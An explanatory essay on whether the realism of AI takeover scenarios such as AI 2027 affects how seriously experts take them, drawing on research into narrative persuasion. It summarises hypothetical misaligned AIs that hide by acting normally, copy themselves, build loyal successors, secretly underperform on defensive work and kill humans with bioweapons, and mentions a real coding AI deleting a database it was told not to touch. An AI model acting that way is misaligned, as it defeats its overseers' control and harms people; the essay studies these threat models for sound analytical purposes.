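# How the realism of AI risk scenarios affects whether experts take them seriously

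## What AI takeover scenarios are and why their realism is disputed

An AI takeover scenario is a story about the future in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain power that humans cannot take back. People who study or warn about advanced AI write these stories to work out how that might happen and to give others something specific to disagree with. The detailed ones include dates, companies, heads of government and committee votes. None of these events have happened yet, so readers have to judge whether they seem plausible. Much of that judgment depends on whether the people in the story act believably, such as whether a company would ignore a certain warning or a president would sign a certain order.

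A scenario is a description of a sequence of future events, including causes and decisions, that a writer presents as possible but not necessarily as the most likely future. "Superintelligent AI could end humanity" is a claim rather than a scenario because it leaves out who built the system, why nobody switched it off, and what it did next.

Most takeover scenarios begin with misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. For example, a company might train a model to be honest but end up with one that has only learned to look honest to whoever is grading it. Misalignment is not enough for a takeover. The essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* uses "takeover-seeking" for an AI, or a set of AIs, actively trying to take over the world, and such an attempt could fail. A takeover scenario therefore has to explain how the attempt succeeds, including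 what humans were doing in the meantime.

### AI 2027

Much of the recent argument about realism concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as its AI systems take over more and more of the company's research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small forecasting nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander.

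In AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, safety researchers at the company OpenBrain have circumstantial evidence by October 2027 that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them. A Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario has two endings depending on its vote. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, the successor wins the trust of nearly everyone in Washington, and in mid-2030 the AI then in charge kills almost all humans with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, two votes switch and the committee decides 6–4 against using Agent-4. OpenBrain shuts it down, and a much larger team of researchers builds a replacement whose reasoning they can read.

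Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed for "predictive accuracy". They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and wrote that, until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started again many times. They report that they were not steering towards any particular ending. The race ending came first, and they added the slowdown branch because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In an appendix, they caution that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

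They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (structured role-plays in which people act as decision-makers responding to unfolding events) and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance or technical AI work. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers $100 to anyone who finds an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. That is a lot of checking for a piece of this kind, but the people who commented on the draft did not necessarily agree with it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the reviewers thanked by name, later published a long attack on the result.

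Alexander rewrote all of AI 2027 to make it engaging, and the team jokes that the fun parts are his and the boring parts theirs. Readers who find it convincing can't easily tell whether the research or the rewriting convinced them. A newspaper profile, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), called the form a "forecast scenario" and likened it to carefully researched science fiction, which seems about right.

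The other is the date in the title. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal, or single most likely, year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. The story ran somewhat faster than they expected, because their medians, the years by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Larsen at the time of publication.

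### How many scenarios there are, and how concrete

AI 2027 has plenty of company. In November 2025 Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, went through 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. They applied three filters:

- A passage counted as a scenario only if it narrated in detail the events leading to the outcome, or gave an abstract but highly detailed argument for how an AI system could bring the outcome about.
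- The scenario had to fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control.
- The outcome had to be specific enough for someone to put a rough figure on the economic damage.

Forty scenarios passed the first two filters, and only 12 passed the third. Four of these end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics, two in disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each in a large war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and mass manipulation. The damage ranges from about $30 billion to $550 trillion.

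Loss of control is a wider category than takeover. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, it includes a real case that Stix and colleagues mention, in which a coding AI wiped a production database after its users had told it to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and the database incident falls far short of this. Eight of the 12 concrete scenarios fall between these two definitions. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and severely slows hospitals and ports, but people eventually take the systems offline. This would be a disaster but not a takeover as defined here. Stix and colleagues argue that ordinary malfunctions could still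 cause a loss of control even if the alignment problem were solved.

The 12 scenarios were counted as concrete because of their outcomes, and a scenario can end in a precisely quantified catastrophe without containing a single believable person. The 28 that failed the filter may still describe their human characters well. Stix and colleagues point out that extinction is unusually easy to quantify, which probably inflates its share. They also left out human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method, although a slow loss of influence is one of the ways people worry an AI takeover could happen.

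The scenarios also differ in how intelligent the AI is. In *AI 2027*, it becomes far more intelligent than any human. *Slopworld 2035* deliberately does the opposite, with AI that is less intelligent than people and a humanity ruined by hype, overconfidence and greed.

### What the scenarios are for

People write scenarios for at least four reasons, and a fair criticism of a scenario written for one reason may not apply to a scenario written for another.

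AI 2027 is presented as a forecast, so it can be judged against what happens. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credits it with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. He co-wrote AI 2027 and is therefore assessing his own team's work, but anyone can check the claim. The claim covers only the early part of the scenario, and a forecast can be right about the technology for a year or two and still be wrong about what a committee does with it.

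Other writers explore several futures without predicting which one will happen. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five core scenarios with two paths each, so ten endings in all. The scenarios vary in how fast AI research speeds itself up and in whether one actor or many control the technology. CFG built them from nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI has automated AI research and whether a binding international safety agreement exists. Of the 512 possible combinations, CFG discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest.

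One of the combinations CFG discarded was a future in which anyone can download powerful AI models for free and no large-scale misuse follows. CFG dropped it "not because it is unlikely", but because futures with misuse are more useful to policymakers and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. Leaving out a likely future for this reason is sensible when preparing officials for trouble, but it would make for a bad forecast. The balance of good and bad endings in such a set therefore doesn't show how likely they are.

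A third use of scenarios is to recommend a course of action. The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026, which Axios' *First look* (2026) described as a prescription for slowing everything down. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world puts off superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* calls itself "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The project does not expect governments to adopt the plan, but it does predict what would happen if they did. So "no government would ever agree to that" is a weaker objection to *AI 2040* than it would be to *AI 2027*, while "the agreement would collapse within a year" is a strong one.

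Another reason to put a policy into a story, according to the AI Futures Project, is that people who try to write a detailed and plausible account of their favourite policy working often find where it fails. The project calls this scenario scrutiny.

The last purpose is persuasion, which writers seldom announce. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, believed the real intention of AI 2027 was to frighten people into action, despite what its writers said about accuracy. Kendiukhov (2026), in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), suspected that several famous takeover stories were attempts to persuade sceptics who think AI could never beat humans who were acting sensibly. Neither critic can be sure what the writers intended, and a piece can have more than one purpose. Kokotajlo and colleagues openly hoped to start a broad conversation about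 how to steer towards good futures.

Trying to persuade does conflict with trying to forecast accurately, though. A writer who wants to convince readers will be tempted to change whatever they find hard to believe, including realistic details about how people behave, which may make the scenario more convincing but less accurate. A sound scenario can also be unpersuasive. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader suspected that much of AI 2040 was too "out there" to persuade policymakers. That doubt leaves open whether the plan would work.

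### What it means to take a scenario seriously

"Experts don't take this seriously" can also mean several things. An expert may find a scenario implausible, where plausibility is a reader's judgment, based on what they know of the world, that something could happen. Or the expert may accept that it could happen but assign it a low probability, which is a number subject to the rules of chance. Taking a scenario seriously can also mean giving it attention, such as by reading it, arguing with it or assigning staff to it, or acting on it, such as by changing a law, a budget or a research plan.

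Marcus shows how far these can come apart. He called AI 2027 a "conceivable" scenario. He then put its probability at practically nothing, by supposing that the story needs eight separate long shots to come off, giving each a 5% chance and treating them as independent:

$$0.05^8 \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-11}$$

That is about one in 26 billion, a figure that depends heavily on the assumption of independence. He still examined the scenario closely, over several thousand words, while wishing that other people would take it less seriously. He also wanted the United States to legislate on the risks of AI, and thought it would be great if the scenario helped.

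Marcus's very low probability applies to the whole story happening as written, including its timetable. He thought it possible, but very far from certain, that AI would escape human control in some way at some time. Some of his reasons are now out of date. He expected AI agents like those in the story's early chapters to remain at the demonstration stage for years, and they did not. But a reader who now rates the technology higher than he did could still doubt the story's account of the politics.

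People can agree on what to do about AI risk without agreeing on how likely a takeover scenario is. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, was written by three people who had worked on *AI 2027* together with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, much as electricity did, and had argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*. The two camps remain far apart on whether AI will transform the world within a decade, but they agree that AI must not control critical systems, that independent auditors should test the most advanced models, and that governments should watch for rapid AI progress taking place in secret. Officials may not need to believe in a takeover by 2030, or even find the story very likely, to adopt those measures.

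Some readers call takeover scenarios unrealistic because they find the humans in them too foolish or too passive. One of the long shots Marcus lists in AI 2027 is that humanity would "go down without a fight". Others, including Kendiukhov, find the humans in the same scenario too competent.

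## How readers decide whether characters and events are believable

Marcus and Kendiukhov could judge the humans in *AI 2027* only by comparing them with what they already believed about people and institutions. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied how readers of fiction make this comparison, and much of what they found should apply to any story about people making decisions.

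Suppose a scenario contains this invented scene. A company asks a national regulator to approve its new AI model. Judith Pell, a former safety engineer, runs the regulator's testing division. On Monday her staff send her a report showing that the model lied to its testers. On Tuesday she approves the model, and the takeover starts from there.

### What a reader does, step by step

According to *Fictionality and Perceived Realism in Experiencing Stories* (Busselle and Bilandzic, 2008), a reader builds connected mental models of the story's world, each character, and the events so far.

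Readers start by assuming that a story's world works like the real one, and then keep track only of the differences. The Pell scene doesn't have to tell them that her country has newspapers, courts and a way to cut off the electricity. This saves the writer a lot of work, but probably also causes many of the objections to takeover scenarios. For example, readers who assume the country has newspapers will wonder why nobody on Pell's staff called one.

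Readers first see a character as a stereotype. If Pell is a regulator, they start with their idea of a regulator, which might be a careful professional or a box-ticker. They revise that picture when they learn that she was a safety engineer, and again with everything she does. They infer her motives and traits from her behaviour, and expect the traits to stay roughly the same.

Each new event then has to fit the earlier events, the characters and the rules of the story's world. By Tuesday, the reader has to find a way to connect a safety engineer, a report of lying and an approval.

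Busselle and Bilandzic argue that readers assume a story is realistic and judge its realism only when something doesn't fit, so the judgments they make partway through are almost always negative. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's argument that people accept what they read by default and need extra effort to reject it. When Gilbert and colleagues interrupted people who were taking in true and false statements, those people mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse.

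When readers object to something implausible in a story, they stop piecing the story together, start questioning it, and become aware of their surroundings again. A good explanation can restore their engagement. Busselle and Bilandzic imagine a police officer in 1960s East Berlin who answers a mobile phone, which looks like a mistake until the reader learns that the officer belongs to a secret agency with technology decades ahead of its time. Without an explanation, readers may remember the objection and judge the story less believable at the end.

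Busselle and Bilandzic distinguish external realism, which is how well a story matches the real world, from narrative realism, which is how consistent the story is with itself. In *Star Wars*, lightsabers are believable, but Yoda firing a handgun would look wrong even though handguns are real. Readers can therefore accept a superhuman AI as one of the rules of a story and still expect the human characters to behave like real people.

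This account is a theory, and the evidence cited for it comes from other researchers' experiments. Albrecht and O'Brien found in 1993 that people read more slowly when a character acted against a known trait, such as a vegetarian eating a cheeseburger. In a 2002 experiment by Rapp and Gerrig, people also slowed down when an event was supposed to have taken longer than the story allowed, and they were less likely to agree that it would occur. Slower reading shows that readers had difficulty with the text, but they may still have believed the story. Only Rapp and Gerrig's question about whether the event would occur comes close to measuring belief, and neither experiment varied how competent a character was.

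### Absorption

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) defined transportation, or absorption in a story, as a state in which attention, mental imagery and feelings all focus on the story's events. They measured it with 15 questions, such as whether the reader wanted to learn how the story ended, which gave a total score from 15 to 105.

In one experiment, 69 undergraduates read a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. They then went back through the story and circled "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed readers circled an average of 4.13 passages, compared with 10.52 for the less absorbed readers.

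Green and Brock's experiment can't show whether absorption made readers less critical or whether noticing false notes made it harder for them to become absorbed, because the students reported their absorption and circled false notes after they had finished reading. Green and Brock lean toward the first explanation and Busselle and Bilandzic's theory predicts the second, but both may be true.

When people rate a story's realism, they are partly rating other qualities, such as how emotionally engaging it is. When the researcher Alice Hall asked focus groups what made television realistic, participants mentioned coherence, but they also called programmes realistic for being emotionally engaging. Two scenarios with identical events could therefore get different realism ratings because one is better written.

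Labeling a story as fact or fiction seems to make little difference to readers. Green and Brock presented the murder to some readers as a newspaper report and to others as magazine fiction, and the label made no reliable difference to how absorbed they were. Many readers could not say afterwards which label they had seen. Among those who could, Green and Brock found a few differences in belief, but these pointed in different directions in different experiments. Reviewing later research in *Narrative Transportation*, Green and Appel (2024) report that most studies also found no effect of the label on absorption, though in one set of experiments a "fact" label made some readers more critical of weak arguments. Presenting a scenario as a forecast may have the same effect.

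### The five parts of perceived realism

Perceived realism is how far a reader finds a story true to the world and consistent with itself. *Perceived Realism* (Cho, Shen and Wilson, 2014) analyzed people's responses to messages on three topics and found that this judgment has five separate parts. For each part, the table gives an invented detail that would make the Pell scene seem more realistic.

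| Part | What the reader asks | A detail that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Could this happen? | The law lets the head of testing approve a model alone. |
| Typicality | Is this like what I have seen in life? | Pell reads the one-page summary and skips the 90-page annex. |
| Factuality | Is this based on something that happened? | The model's lie closely follows one that a real company has reported. |
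| Narrative consistency | Does the story hang together? | Pell approved a model with a milder fault in an earlier chapter, and the writer showed why. |
| Perceptual (production) quality | Does it look and sound right? | The report appears on the page with a reference number and blacked-out lines. |

Cho and colleagues found that plausibility predicted how emotionally involved people became, but not whether they identified with a character, meaning that they took on the character's point of view. Typicality predicted identification but not emotional involvement. Consistency and production quality predicted how highly people rated the message. Involvement, identification and the rating of the message each predicted attitudes. Factuality isn't among the links they highlight. These are all statistical associations between people's answers, so the study can't show that making a message more plausible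 would change anyone's attitude.

This suggests that basing a scene on a real incident may help a scenario writer less than someone who values sources would hope. The incident makes the scene more factual, but a reader may still find it implausible that the official in the scene would behave the same way.

### Familiar behaviour that still seems unbelievable

Most people who have worked in a large organisation have met someone who signs things without reading them. Pell's approval is therefore typical, which usually makes an event more believable. In experiments by Shapiro (2003), people rated stories as more real the more typical they were, and the link held when viewers used dials to rate television moment by moment.

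Many readers who believe that officials often approve things they shouldn't would still doubt that Pell would approve this one. By Tuesday they are thinking about a former safety engineer who has just received a report of lying, not about officials in general. Busselle and Bilandzic stress that readers want to know why characters act as they do, and whether an action fits the character's traits and motives. Their example is a police officer who breaks down in tears over a victim she has never met. Police officers do cry, and a writer could easily explain why she does, but without an explanation readers will question the character.

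The writer can fix this by giving Pell a motive. Perhaps the last four models also lied in testing and caused no trouble once released. Perhaps the minister has told her that a foreign competitor will launch on Friday, and her predecessor lost the job over a delay. Pell is still just as wrong, but the reader can see why she made the decision. Green and Appel note that a reader may feel angry at a character who makes a foolish choice. This anger is a fairly good sign, because a reader who is angry with Pell has accepted that she did it. A writer collecting comments on a draft should therefore distinguish "what an idiot" from "nobody would do that."

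Giving a character a motive for a mistake makes a scene more convincing, but not necessarily more accurate. Real officials sometimes make terrible decisions for no particular reason, or for reasons that nobody can reconstruct afterwards, so a scenario in which every mistake has a clear motive makes more sense than the real world does.

Readers also ask whether an action would work. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* (Carron, Blanc and Brigaud, 2022) examined dilemmas in which a person can sacrifice one life to save several. Many people find the best-known ones far-fetched. In one, the only way to stop a runaway trolley is to push a man in front of it, and readers may accept the trolley but doubt that a body would stop it. In the first experiment, conducted during the pandemic with 140 French participants, setting a medical dilemma in the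 pandemic did not make people more willing to sacrifice one patient for the others. The next experiment varied both the setting and the plausibility of the action. The setting again made no difference, but people chose the sacrifice more often when the action was plausible.

This experiment is one of the closest to the problem of the foolish official, because it separates a realistic setting from a believable act. But it measured what people would choose to do, not whether they believed a character would do it. Carron and colleagues also describe earlier work by Körner and others, which divided the plausibility of an action into whether it would have the stated result and whether there were reasonable alternatives. Takeover scenarios raise both questions. Readers may ask whether one approval would really be enough to lose control of the model, and whether someone could just switch it off.

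Details that don't affect what happens in a story need less care. *The Moderating Influence of Narrative Causality as an Untapped Pool of Variance*, a study of stories about the environment, found that external realism made readers more likely to accept information only when the information was part of the story's chain of cause and effect. Pell's decision is part of that chain, but the layout of her office is not, unless the model's escape depends on it.

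### Whether a believable story changes what people think

Narrative persuasion is a change in beliefs or attitudes caused by a story. *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion* (Adornetti, 2023) cites a 2016 meta-analysis by Braddock and Dillard, which pooled the results of earlier studies and found that stories can shift beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

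In Green and Brock's first experiment with a murder story, which involved 97 undergraduates, the more absorbed readers thought fatal stabbings were more common than the less absorbed readers did, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. They also supported restricting psychiatric patients' freedom more strongly, by a similar amount, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the next two experiments, the differences were about 0.3 of a standard deviation for beliefs about stabbings and only about 0.15 for views on patients' freedom.

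Green and Brock also tested whether people who already feared violence became more absorbed in the story. They recorded the beliefs of another 50 students five to nine weeks before the students read it, and found that those beliefs did not predict absorption. In a later experiment with 258 participants, they gave some readers a distracting task, which lowered both their absorption and their agreement with the story's implications. This is better evidence that absorption affects agreement, but the experiment varied how people read, not how realistic the characters were.

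*Stories in Action* (Walsh, Vaida and colleagues, 2023) argues that people reading a story are less likely to feel manipulated or to argue back. It gives the example of Brazil, where soap operas showed very small families for decades. The economist Eliana La Ferrara and colleagues compared areas that began receiving the network's signal at different times, and estimated that the programmes lowered fertility by about 7%. The soap operas did not argue for smaller families. Viewers also watched them for years, whereas most people will read an AI takeover scenario only once.

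The most awkward results for scenario writers come from *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (Nera, Pantazi and Klein, 2018), which tested whether conspiracy fiction makes people believe in conspiracies. Participants watched an episode of *The X-Files* in which a global elite uses alien technology to take over the United States. Some answered questions about related conspiracy beliefs after watching, and a control group answered them before.

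In the first experiment, with 78 people in Belgium, those who watched the 44-minute episode believed slightly less in the conspiracies than the control group, averaging 4.35 against 4.83 on a seven-point scale. The difference could easily have been due to chance. The second experiment, with 166 people in the UK, used a written recap and the last eight minutes of the episode, and found no difference. Together, the results favoured no effect over a persuasive effect by 20 to 1.

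Adornetti objects that Nera and colleagues never measured the same people before and after, so the control group might have been more conspiracy-minded to begin with. This could well have happened in the first experiment, despite random allocation, because each group had about 40 people. The second experiment was larger and adjusted for people's general tendency to believe in conspiracies, so this is less of a worry there, though measuring everyone twice would still have been better.

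On seven-point scales, viewers in the second experiment gave the episode 5.06 for consistency and 4.75 for enjoyment, but only 4.21 for plausibility and 3.31 for factuality. A story can evidently be coherent and enjoyable without changing beliefs. Viewers who found the episode less plausible also argued with it more in their heads, a strong correlation (−0.67).

Nera and colleagues suggest that the episode did not persuade because it was far from anyone's experience, many people look down on conspiracy theories, and the characters offered little real evidence. They contrast it with Oliver Stone's film *JFK*, which shifted viewers' beliefs in an earlier study and which Stone presented as the product of serious research. They also cite work suggesting that strong arguments inside a story matter most when readers start out sceptical. They proposed these explanations after seeing the results,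 and the experiments did not test them.

AI takeover scenarios describe a hidden and very powerful adversary that no reader has met, as the *X-Files* episode does, and the serious ones come with research, as *JFK* did. Both are probably better guides to how readers will receive a takeover scenario than a story about a murder in a shopping mall, because readers are already familiar with malls and murders.

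The *X-Files* experiments also help explain why readers disagree so much about the humans in takeover scenarios. People with a stronger general belief in conspiracies found the episode more plausible (a correlation of 0.57) and, to a lesser extent, more consistent (0.30). By the same logic, someone who thinks institutions usually do their jobs badly will find Pell realistic, while someone who has watched a regulator do its job well will find her insulting. Neither reaction is strong evidence of how a real regulator would behave.

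### Whether experts read differently

None of these experiments used an AI scenario or set out to recruit specialists. Green and Brock tested American undergraduates, and Nera and colleagues recruited through Facebook and an online panel. Experts probably follow the same basic steps to understand a story, because they also have to work out who is doing what and why. The size of any change in belief is much less likely to be the same, because a researcher may have spent ten years arguing about AI risk and so have more to defend than a student with no firm view on psychiatric patients.

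Experts are plausibly harder to absorb in a story than other readers. They know more, so they have more chances to notice a mistake. Green and Appel suggest that when a story contradicts readers' own experience, they may start reading critically, which breaks their absorption. Experts also often read to judge, and that kind of task interferes with absorption. In Green and Brock's later experiment, readers given the distracting task of looking for words too hard for a ten-year-old scored 58.97 for absorption, against 63.81 for readers given ordinary instructions. Someone asked to review a draft scenario is in a similar position.

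Attention also affects how realistic a story seems. *Realism Judgments and Mental Resources* (2012) found support for the idea that people start with an expectation of how realistic a story will be, and revise it only if they have enough spare mental capacity to consider the evidence in the story. An expert who expects a scenario to be science fiction may keep that opinion after skimming it, but could find it more or less realistic than they expected after reading it closely.

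But knowledge can also make readers more absorbed in a story. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, Green (2004) found that readers of a story about a gay man at a college fraternity reunion were more absorbed if they had gay friends or relatives, or knew about fraternities. Green and Appel add that people who enjoy hard thinking tend to become more absorbed in written stories.

These findings are consistent if a reader's response depends on whether the story agrees with what they know. A former official who recognises the way Pell's meeting goes wrong will probably be more gripped than a layperson, but one who knows that no regulator could approve a model overnight will balk at the line where that happens. Expertise is also narrow. A machine-learning researcher may accept an unrealistic cabinet meeting but reject the scenario over an unrealistic training run, while the former official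 may do the reverse.

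## How competent to make the humans in the story

Anyone writing a takeover scenario has to decide how capable the AI is and how well people respond to it, and each choice limits the other. The AI has to be brilliant to beat competent people, who would otherwise switch it off, but a much weaker one could take over if people were careless. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Kendiukhov complains that nearly all the famous scenarios have competent people and a brilliant AI.

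### The case for less competent humans

Kendiukhov names five stories that he thinks assume fairly competent people, including *AI 2027* and the short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. The plots differ, but the AIs tend to hide by behaving normally, get around physical obstacles by working through people, make many copies of themselves, and use biological weapons or nanotechnology near the end.

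Kendiukhov suspects that writers invent an AI that can beat people who are paying attention because they want to persuade sceptics. Their stories are then about whether a very intelligent AI could defeat a reasonably competent civilisation. He thinks writers have hardly explored whether a moderately intelligent AI could cause a catastrophe in a civilisation that handles new technology badly. In such a low-competence scenario, the disaster happens because people and institutions respond badly to the AI.

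In his main example, AIs that are slightly better than humans at the relevant science work with human sympathisers on a supervirus. The work is slow, takes many experiments, and partly appears on public blogs, so a competent civilisation would catch these AIs easily. But in the example, the people who care have no power, and those with power are busy, believe the worry is overblown, or are helping.

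His other examples are closer to ordinary office life. A ministry phones an AI company and tells it to turn off a safety filter that is hurting the country's competitiveness. A company leaves out an alignment technique because it would raise costs by 2%. An employee raises an alarm, and the company treats the warning as a personnel problem. Some people openly help a misaligned AI because they like its goals or because it pays well, so it never has to manipulate anyone. Readers can judge these scenes more easily than a nanotechnology plot because most have seen managers and officials do something similar.

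Two older pieces come close to what he wants. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes society better at getting what it can measure, at the expense of what it can't. Andrew Critch described companies automating in competition with one another until the economy no longer serves human survival. Both describe gradual drift, whereas in a low-competence scenario the AIs can have obviously bad goals and pursue them in obviously dangerous ways, and people still fail to respond adequately.

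Kendiukhov concedes that the existing scenarios may well be more likely than the ones he is asking for, and that a full takeover may require an AI far beyond human ability. He claims that people neglect low-competence scenarios, not that they are the most probable kind. He hopes they would point to cheap fixes and remove the false comfort of thinking that nothing terrible can happen until superintelligence arrives.

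### Whether the government in AI 2027 is competent

Kokotajlo doesn't accept that *AI 2027* has a competent American government, according to a commenter on Kendiukhov's essay. One of the scenario's writers said the same in *agi probably not 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The writer said that the race ending, and to a large extent the slowdown ending, shows "an incompetent, bumbling government" that company bosses and lobbyists push around.

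The reader who prompted this reply agreed that the story contains some incompetence, but still thought it gave the executive branch implausible foresight and was oddly flattering to Donald Trump and JD Vance. The reader also admitted that anger about American tariffs might be clouding their judgment. Nera and colleagues found something similar among viewers of *The X-Files*.

The two sides may also mean different things by competence. To respond well to a dangerous AI, a government has to notice the problem, understand it, have the power to act, and choose the right action. The officials in *AI 2027* sit on a committee that has the evidence about Agent-4, and in the race ending they choose badly. In Kendiukhov's version, nobody would have convened the committee. A writer will do better to pick the step at which each institution fails than to decide only that "the government is incompetent."

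### Incompetence gets in the AI's way too

A commenter on Kendiukhov's essay raised what seems to be the most serious difficulty with it. If people are bad at everything, they will also be bad at building AI. The commenter's argument goes like this:

1. Without an AI that can rapidly improve itself, a disaster that kills everyone is much less likely.
2. AI research depends on many things continuing to work, such as chip factories.
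3. Low-competence failures probably get worse gradually, with no sudden jump to overwhelming power.
4. There is therefore a wide range of disasters that are big enough to stop the chip factories or the research labs but small enough to leave survivors.

The commenter imagines AI systems that become good at hacking but stay bad at writing secure code. Every machine-learning package contains a backdoor that steals computing power. A million research papers appear each day, nearly all of them worthless but plausible at first glance. People go back to pen and paper, chip production mostly stops, and nobody can build anything more dangerous. Another commenter hoped for a near miss that does severe damage and frightens organisations into being careful.

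Neither reply rules out Kendiukhov's scenario, but a writer who wants to use it has to answer both. The humans must be competent enough to build the AI yet still incompetent enough to lose to it, often within the same company. This is possible, since a firm can have superb engineers and managers who ignore them, but the writer has to show it. The writer also has to explain why nobody learned from the smaller disasters that would probably come first.

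Human folly could also spoil the AI's plans. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus complains that only the humans in doom stories meet "friction", the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word for the obstacles a plan meets in practice. Elkus compares the scheming AI with Vladimir Putin planning the invasion of Ukraine. Putin relied on a small circle, and everyone from informants to senior officers passed on what he wanted to hear. An AI without a body would depend on people even more than Putin did. It would have to work through accomplices who lie, steal and invent data, and through a public that American health officials could not persuade to wear masks. Elkus also mentions Uber and Lyft drivers, managed by software, who worked together to trick it into raising prices.

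Elkus accepts that none of this refutes the takeover stories. It also weakens some plots more than others. An AI that needs thousands of people to carry out precise instructions should struggle badly, but the same human failings help an AI that only needs a few people to neglect a task, such as reading a report or revoking a password. Most of Kendiukhov's office scenes rely on this kind of neglect, although his supervirus needs competent helpers.

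### The rest of the world has to do something

A scenario can portray one company and one government realistically and still seem false because everyone else does nothing. The journalist Timothy B. Lee objected to something like this in Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, written in 2024, before *AI 2027* appeared. His example is *The Imitation Game*, a film in which the codebreaker Alan Turing and about six colleagues build and run a codebreaking machine. Turing has a single idea in a bar, and it cracks the German codes within minutes of his return. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, and they spent months gradually reducing the time it took to read a message.

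Lee thinks doom stories make both of the film's simplifications, with too few characters and a single moment that changes everything. He mainly criticizes Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which one AI improves itself very quickly and then controls the world. Lee points out that Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 models credits 736 people, against about 170 for Llama 2, even though Meta was by then using AI to prepare much of the training data. He also argues that there won't be only one superhuman AI, because companies sell access to millions of customers. A person playing against the best chess program will lose, but would have a much fairer game with the help of another strong program.

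Parts of Lee's argument are out of date. He relied on ChatGPT starting afresh with each conversation and saw little reason to give AI systems broad goals of their own, but companies now run agents that work on long tasks with little supervision. His complaint about the number of characters doesn't depend on any of that, and it applies well to *AI 2027*, where two votes on a committee of ten decide whether humanity survives. It is quite believable that a small committee would make such a decision, but harder to believe that no other company, court, army or foreign government does anything that matters as much.

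Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related objection in *My response to AI 2027*, published that July. He left aside when superhuman AI will arrive and looked at how the race ending kills everyone. He noticed that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today, although medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that a world with such medicine can also protect itself against germs.

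He gives rough numbers. Suppose cleaner air cuts the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing (so that infected people know to stay at home) cuts it by 3, and a modest boost to people's immune defences cuts it by 1.5:

$$4 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 18$$

In an unprotected population, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. Dividing by 18 reduces that to one or fewer, so outbreaks would die out. These factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works just as well alongside the others. Imperfect defences could also be enough for Buterin's argument, because an AI that already held a powerful position might decide not to risk an attack that had a high chance of even partly failing.

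Buterin lists three conditions for his defence to work. Local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack everyone at once, and it must not control what people read so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. To help with the third, he would give people their own AI to check what the more powerful one tells them.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The misaligned AIs planning the attack would also develop the defensive technology, and they could secretly do a poor job of the parts that matter. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, thought OpenBrain's staff could detect this. The staff could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for their own 50, and become suspicious if the AI had missed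 a good one.

Kokotajlo doubted that a few suspicious employees could convince their colleagues that the AI was evil, when it might only have different priorities. Lukas Finnveden objected that it would make a substantial difference if the whole company wanted the defences built. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a different situation. He had been imagining leaders who trust the AI and worry about China and terrorists, with perhaps a few doubters lower down.

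So a disagreement about germs and air filters became one about whether a company's management would believe its own staff. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted for similar reasons that defences would appear in time. He said that governments did not shut down risky virus research even after Covid-19, and that nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. Buterin may be right that a competent civilisation could build these defences, but ours might not build them.

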